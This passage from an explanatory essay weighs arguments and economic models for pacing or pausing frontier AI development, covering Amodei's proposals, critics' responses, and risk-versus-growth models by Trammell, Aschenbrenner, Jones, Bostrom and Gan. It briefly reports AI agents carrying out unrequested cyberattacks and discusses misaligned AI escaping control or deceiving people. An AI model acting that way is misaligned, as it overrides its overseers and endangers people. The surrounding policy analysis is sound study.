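Mowshowitz, who is closer to Leahy on AI, reports that Verdon briefly admitted that growth and free energy are not his only ultimate values. This was Verdon's most important concession because it undermines the thermodynamic case for acceleration. If other things matter too, people can reasonably give up some growth to protect them. Mowshowitz also complains that Verdon kept switching between modest claims and much stronger ones. A LessWrong commenter objected more bluntly to valuing whatever grows most, saying that the word for such a thing is "cancer",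 which tends to kill its host.

Leahy argued that society has to set bounds on competition, and acknowledged that the state ultimately backs them with force. Verdon afterwards portrayed this as a call for violence. Mowshowitz rejects that reading but thinks Leahy chose his words badly. Leahy was in the weaker position later in the debate, when it turned to institutions, regulation and what he himself would do. Mowshowitz grants that many of Verdon's questions to Leahy "lack good answers". Probably the hardest problem for Leahy's side is how to make a regulator strong enough to stop a dangerous AI project without creating the centralised power that Verdon fears.

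### Amodei's proposal to pace AI

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they turned to the government because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors.

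In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei writes that slowing down makes sense now but did not when people called for a pause in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so using them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. He believes the danger would fall greatly if a slowdown gained a year or two and companies spent that time on alignment.

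Two developments persuaded him that the time was needed. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. A group of AI agents had also carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

Amodei proposes three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
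- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Pacing in this sense means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Unlike a halt, it would let companies keep training better models, and Amodei expects progress to "still seem fast". The objection that slowing AI leads to stagnation is therefore weak against his proposal, but much stronger against Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop the most capable AI for as long as it takes.

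Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same day and promised evaluators similar access, in a post quoted by Reece (2026) in *Pacing the frontier*. Two days later he added that pacing does not mean stopping, and that companies need not wait for Congress or an antitrust exemption. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the work is safe, before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly.

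David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished but to stop asking for favours. As Constantin reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), he said they wanted an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel", and that product liability should keep them in check instead of an approval process. The worry about a cartel is reasonable, since companies that agree to produce less can raise prices and shut out newcomers. But liability is a weak protection against the worst outcomes, because a court cannot make a company pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction. Sacks thinks such outcomes are unlikely, and told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*) that the fear was "becoming a panic".

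Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, urged companies to develop AI at full speed and said there was zero chance that it would destroy the world by 2030. Dina (2026) points out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August* that weeks earlier he had said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. He also said that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Even if Huang is right about 2030, most of the danger may come in the decade after it. A rule against releasing unsafe products would also not cover a model that caused harm while its developers were still testing it.

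Nvidia makes its money selling chips for AI, so Huang has an obvious interest in fast development. Amodei has interests too. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not want the industry to police itself. Amodei's use of outside evaluators answers part of this objection, but only if they are independent of the companies. Sacks doubts that METR, the evaluator Amodei names as an example, is independent.

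The disagreement that divides Thiel from his critics also underlies these disputes. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, fear that a small group will control AI, while Amodei and his allies fear that dangerous abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. Someone who holds both fears has to ask which controls on AI would concentrate power least.

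In November Amodei outlined legislation based on the proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing in general. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first and because AI's benefits are great. But he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

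Anthropic also took some steps alone. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and promised to wait 14 days before using a new leading model for research on better ones (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The difference suggests that a company will do much less alone than it would accept if its rivals had to do the same.

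People more worried than Amodei think this falls far short. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz supports Amodei's call for strong liability and for leaving states free to pass stricter laws, but calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He also complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful companies can make the risk very small. If Mowshowitz is right, a company that races to the front to set a good example speeds up the race without making it safe enough.

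### Positions between the two sides

Buterin calls his position defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. His examples include vaccines, better ventilation against airborne disease, secure software and tools that help the public judge what is true. This approach addresses fears of both dangerous technology and world government, since a world that can defend itself has less need of such a government. It is most convincing for pandemics and cyberattacks. It is much less clear whether any such defence would hold against a misaligned superintelligence.

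Buterin seems to share that doubt. In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), he proposes, as a last resort, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would run only with weekly permission from several international bodies. The permission would cover every chip or none, so nobody could use it to favour friends or punish rivals. Even with that safeguard, a leading advocate of decentralisation is proposing global control over computing, which shows how hard it is to rely on defence alone.

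Writers in progress studies, a movement that investigates why technology and living standards improve, tend to regard stagnation as a serious problem, but some also count safety as part of progress. Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, argues in *Towards a Philosophy of Safety* (2022) that people achieve safety through work and invention, as they did with clean water and safer machines. On this view, a company that delays a model to make it safer is still contributing to progress, though this leaves open how long the delay should be.

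Most Americans prefer a cautious approach to AI. When Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked about 3,100 US adults in spring 2025 to choose between two priorities for government, 80% chose maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules. The question combined safety with data security, so some respondents may have been thinking of their personal records. It also did not mention the cures or economic growth that a slower pace might delay.

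## Whether slowing AI raises or lowers the total risk

Most of the formal models that economists and philosophers have built of this question use the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard adds up to H over some period, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). At a steady 0.1% a year, the total after a century is 0.1 and the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. After a thousand years, the total is 1 and the chance is 63%. If the total grows without limit, catastrophe is eventually certain, so humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls fast enough for the total to level off.

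State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals are an example, since every year with them brings another chance of war. Transition risk comes from moving to a new level, however long the move takes. Taking fifteen years instead of five to build the first superintelligence doesn't make it less likely to be misaligned and escape, unless developers use the extra ten to make it safer. Slowing down therefore adds state risk, and it lowers transition risk only if people use the time to make the transition safer.

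### Why a complete stop is not safe

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with state risk alone. (Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a first version by himself in 2020, and he and the economist Philip Trammell revised the joint paper in December 2025.) In the simplest model of the 2024 version, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Total risk is then the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

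total risk = ∫ δ(A) · (dt/dA) dA,

where δ(A) is the hazard rate at level A and dt/dA is the time that each unit of progress takes. Passing through a dangerous stretch twice as fast halves the risk there. If technology stops for good at a level with any hazard at all, the total grows forever and catastrophe becomes certain.

A catastrophe that is certain to happen eventually can still be a long way off. If the risk were 0.1% a year, the average wait would be a thousand years, and a ten-year halt would add only about one percentage point of risk. Aschenbrenner warned in the abstract of the 2020 version that even short-term stagnation could greatly curtail humanity's future, but the argument about a permanent stop does not support that claim by itself.

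Speeding up doesn't guarantee survival either. It helps only if more advanced technology eventually brings the hazard rate down towards zero, and the simple model gives no reason to expect that. The 2024 version therefore adds a second mechanism, in which richer societies spend more on safety. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their wellbeing and they value their lives more, so a sensible planner would give up a growing share of consumption for protection. Risk first rises with technology and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve and have also proposed for pollution.

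In the paper's simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today, peaks in about 25 years and then declines, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap forward in all technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. That gain would disappear if the leap also brought forward an AI system and so exposed humanity to a one-off risk of just over 1% that it would otherwise have avoided.

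Growth can also continue forever and still be too slow to prevent a catastrophe. With the simulation's parameters, humanity can survive indefinitely only if technology eventually grows faster than the fifth power of time. In Jones's formula, a constant number of researchers makes knowledge grow only as the cube root of time. If the two models are combined and consumption is assumed to rise in step with knowledge, even a stable population without artificial researchers would eventually suffer a catastrophe. This is probably the best formal support for the fear of stagnation, though it concerns a slowdown that lasts for many centuries.

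### Why the result does not settle the case for AI

The 2024 result applies when every technology speeds up together, including the protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it fails. Suppose new technology raises the hazard rate, while separate safety measures cut it on a fixed schedule, in proportion to 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows slightly slower than linearly, the total risk is finite. If someone speeds it up to slightly faster than linear growth and the safety measures stay on schedule, the total risk becomes infinite and survival becomes impossible. People who want to slow AI similarly fear that AI capabilities will outrun safety research.

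Transition risk also changes the result. If each new technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, running the experiments faster or slower does not change the total risk, but never running the dangerous ones avoids their risk. In the model of pure transition risk in the 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, stopping completely is the safest path. In a passage of the revised version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. But they also say there that with any state risk, the safest growth rate remains above zero, and they write in the abstract that this rate "is typically positive and may easily be high".

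2PM, a business newsletter, takes the paper as a case against slowing down in general: "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." This goes well beyond the model, which does not count halting one dangerous technology while others advance as stagnation. The paper's 2024 version also says that it is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth lowers risk in the model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. It names Andreessen's hostility to AI regulation as a position the paper does not support.

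Most criticism has been of the 2020 version. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that it made consumption the source of existential risk, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The 2024 version makes technology the source, and its authors believe this answers him. Carl Shulman's objection is harder to answer. Quoted in a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, he complained that the model treats policy on existential risk as if all of humanity decided it together. In reality, companies and countries compete, and each bears only part of the harm it might cause. The 2024 version acknowledges that bad enough policy could reverse its conclusion, so anyone who applies it to AI has to judge how well governments will respond.

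### When waiting pays: an illustration

A small example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of risk trade off. Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 10% one-off risk of existential catastrophe, and that safety work cuts this risk by 5% of itself each year. Suppose also that other existential risks run at a rate h until the launch, and that a successful launch ends them. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch after t years is

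e^(−ht) × (1 − 0.1·e^(−0.05t)).

| Years of waiting | Chance of survival if h is 0.1% a year | Chance of survival if h is 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 93.0% | 85.0% |
| 33 | 94.9% | 70.5% |
| 100 | 90.4% | 36.8% |

If other risks are 0.1% a year, waiting about 33 years minimises the total risk. The first year of waiting removes about half a percentage point of AI risk and adds only a tenth of a point of other risk. After 33 years, AI risk has fallen to about 2%, and another year would remove only a tenth of a point, no more than it adds. If other risks are 1% a year, even the first year of waiting adds more risk than it removes. Waiting lowers the total risk only if other risks are below about 0.56% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 0.1% for today's hazard rate, a figure they take from the economist Nicholas Stern, but nobody knows the true rate. A 2021 model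 by Binder, which Bostrom (2026) summarises in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is based on the same reasoning.

The case for haste on grounds of survival depends on a successful superintelligence ending the other risks, or at least greatly reducing them. If it left the danger of nuclear war unchanged, the world would face that danger with or without a delay, and waiting to make AI safer would always lower the total risk. On the other hand, if AI systems already in use make pandemics or wars more likely, those risks may rise during a delay.

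### How much risk extra wealth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk people should accept in exchange for growth, rather than how to keep the risk as low as possible. He supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, a deliberately generous assumption, and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use, a figure he calls "completely made up". In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. On these assumptions, people should keep using AI until that multiple reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

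How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. The multiple then rises so slowly that it reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and people accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. At 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and people stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk of extinction for a 57% rise in consumption. At 3, they accept only a 2% risk.

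Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a coefficient of 1.5 as a central estimate. With that value, Jones's formula gives about eight years of AI, after which consumption is 2.25 times today's and the cumulative risk is nearly 8%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right policy in all of these cases is to stop at once, because growth divided by risk is only 5 and a year of life is already worth 6. Doubling the estimated annual risk can therefore reduce the recommended duration from forty years of AI to none, and experts' estimates of the risk differ by much more than a factor of two.

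Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion. They compare futures in which AI takes over the main decisions in the economy, some with great abundance and others with human extinction. With realistic risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and might give up such AI altogether if the risk could not be eliminated. They find that this result changes only if wellbeing can rise without limit, as Jones assumes in the logarithmic case, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

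Jones makes an exception for AI that also reduces death rates. In that case people can accept much larger risks, because once they are rich, longer life is worth more to them than extra consumption.

### Bostrom's argument for launching early

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes that exception much further. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. The average person alive today can expect about 40 more years. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would conquer ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance of immediate universal death is x, launching beats never launching when

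(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success only raised remaining life expectancy to 60 years, it would be 33%.

Besides comparing launching AI with never launching it, Bostrom asks how long to wait while safety improves. In his basic timing model, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. A long wait isn't worthwhile if safety improves very quickly, because little time is needed, or very slowly, because waiting then reduces the risk too little. The best delay is longer for people who care less about distant years, because the centuries of extra life they might gain from AI count for less.

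In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up sharply once researchers can study a finished system instead of its weaker predecessors. The best plan is then often to build that system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a pause could backfire, for example by driving work into secret military programmes or requiring the kind of control apparatus that Thiel fears.

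These short delays follow from the person-affecting view, which counts ordinary deaths against delay in the same way as existential risk. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die each year. Suppose the initial risk from AI is 50% and safety work reduces it by 5% of its current level each year. Under Bostrom's basic timing model, people should then launch after about 9 years, when the risk is still 32%. Someone who only wanted to maximise humanity's chance of survival, with other existential risks at 0.1% a year, would wait about 65 years, until the AI risk was 2%.

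Bostrom himself made the best-known argument for accepting delay, in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). On the impersonal view, a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the lives the future could contain over billions of years, while extinction loses them all. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The two papers are consistent because they answer the question from different moral views, and the 2026 paper leaves the impersonal view for later work.

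The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this choice of focus reckless. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, and thinks old people's wish to spare the young roughly cancels young people's wish to save the old. But Häggström points out that Bostrom counts only living relatives, although many people also care whether humanity continues. Häggström thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of everyone being killed in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and argues that nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees.

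The simplest calculation also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, if the rest then live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept the certain deaths, and the gamble is worse still for anyone who gives future people even a little weight, because it would probably leave no survivors to have children. Bostrom says his models do not by themselves imply any policy, and the later ones allow for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives.

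A more practical objection is that superintelligence may not be the only way to live much longer. Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to wait as long as 50 years if people could foresee ordinary medicine or narrower AI greatly reducing death rates. He models such a fall but doesn't estimate how likely it is, although that directly affects how urgent his case is.

### What a year of safety research might buy

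In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies the same accounting to recent proposals for pacing AI, including Amodei's. Gan models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI models and safety research. The laboratory's AI models are dangerous while they are in use, which is a state risk, and each time the laboratory makes a stronger one, which is a transition risk. Gan calls the transition risk "step hazard".

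The starting figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. In Gan's alternative, the laboratory spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows the original development path a year late. Available computing power quadruples in that year, so the laboratory can repeat the path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from the laboratory's services over five years, and get nothing for the first two and a half years.

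Unlike Bostrom, Gan has the laboratory pause before it builds the most capable systems. This works because the model assumes that lessons from early systems still protect against later ones. When Gan instead assumes that research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and that half of what researchers learn goes out of date, a single 12-month pause works best about nine months in. The remaining risk is then 27%, compared with 30% for the same pause at the start, so in this scenario pausing at all matters far more than when the pause begins.

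The 75% is disputed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 to 10%. But the result depends most on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. Gan infers that each month cuts all later hazard by 8.3%, based on the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%, and on an assumption that such rules would work like a 12-month pause. The 8% result allows for research being only 69% as productive as this. If it were less than 57% as productive, no schedule could keep the monthly risk under Gan's chosen limit without delaying AI by more than a year, the time a rival would need to catch up. If safety research achieved nothing, a pause would only prolong the danger from the models already in use.
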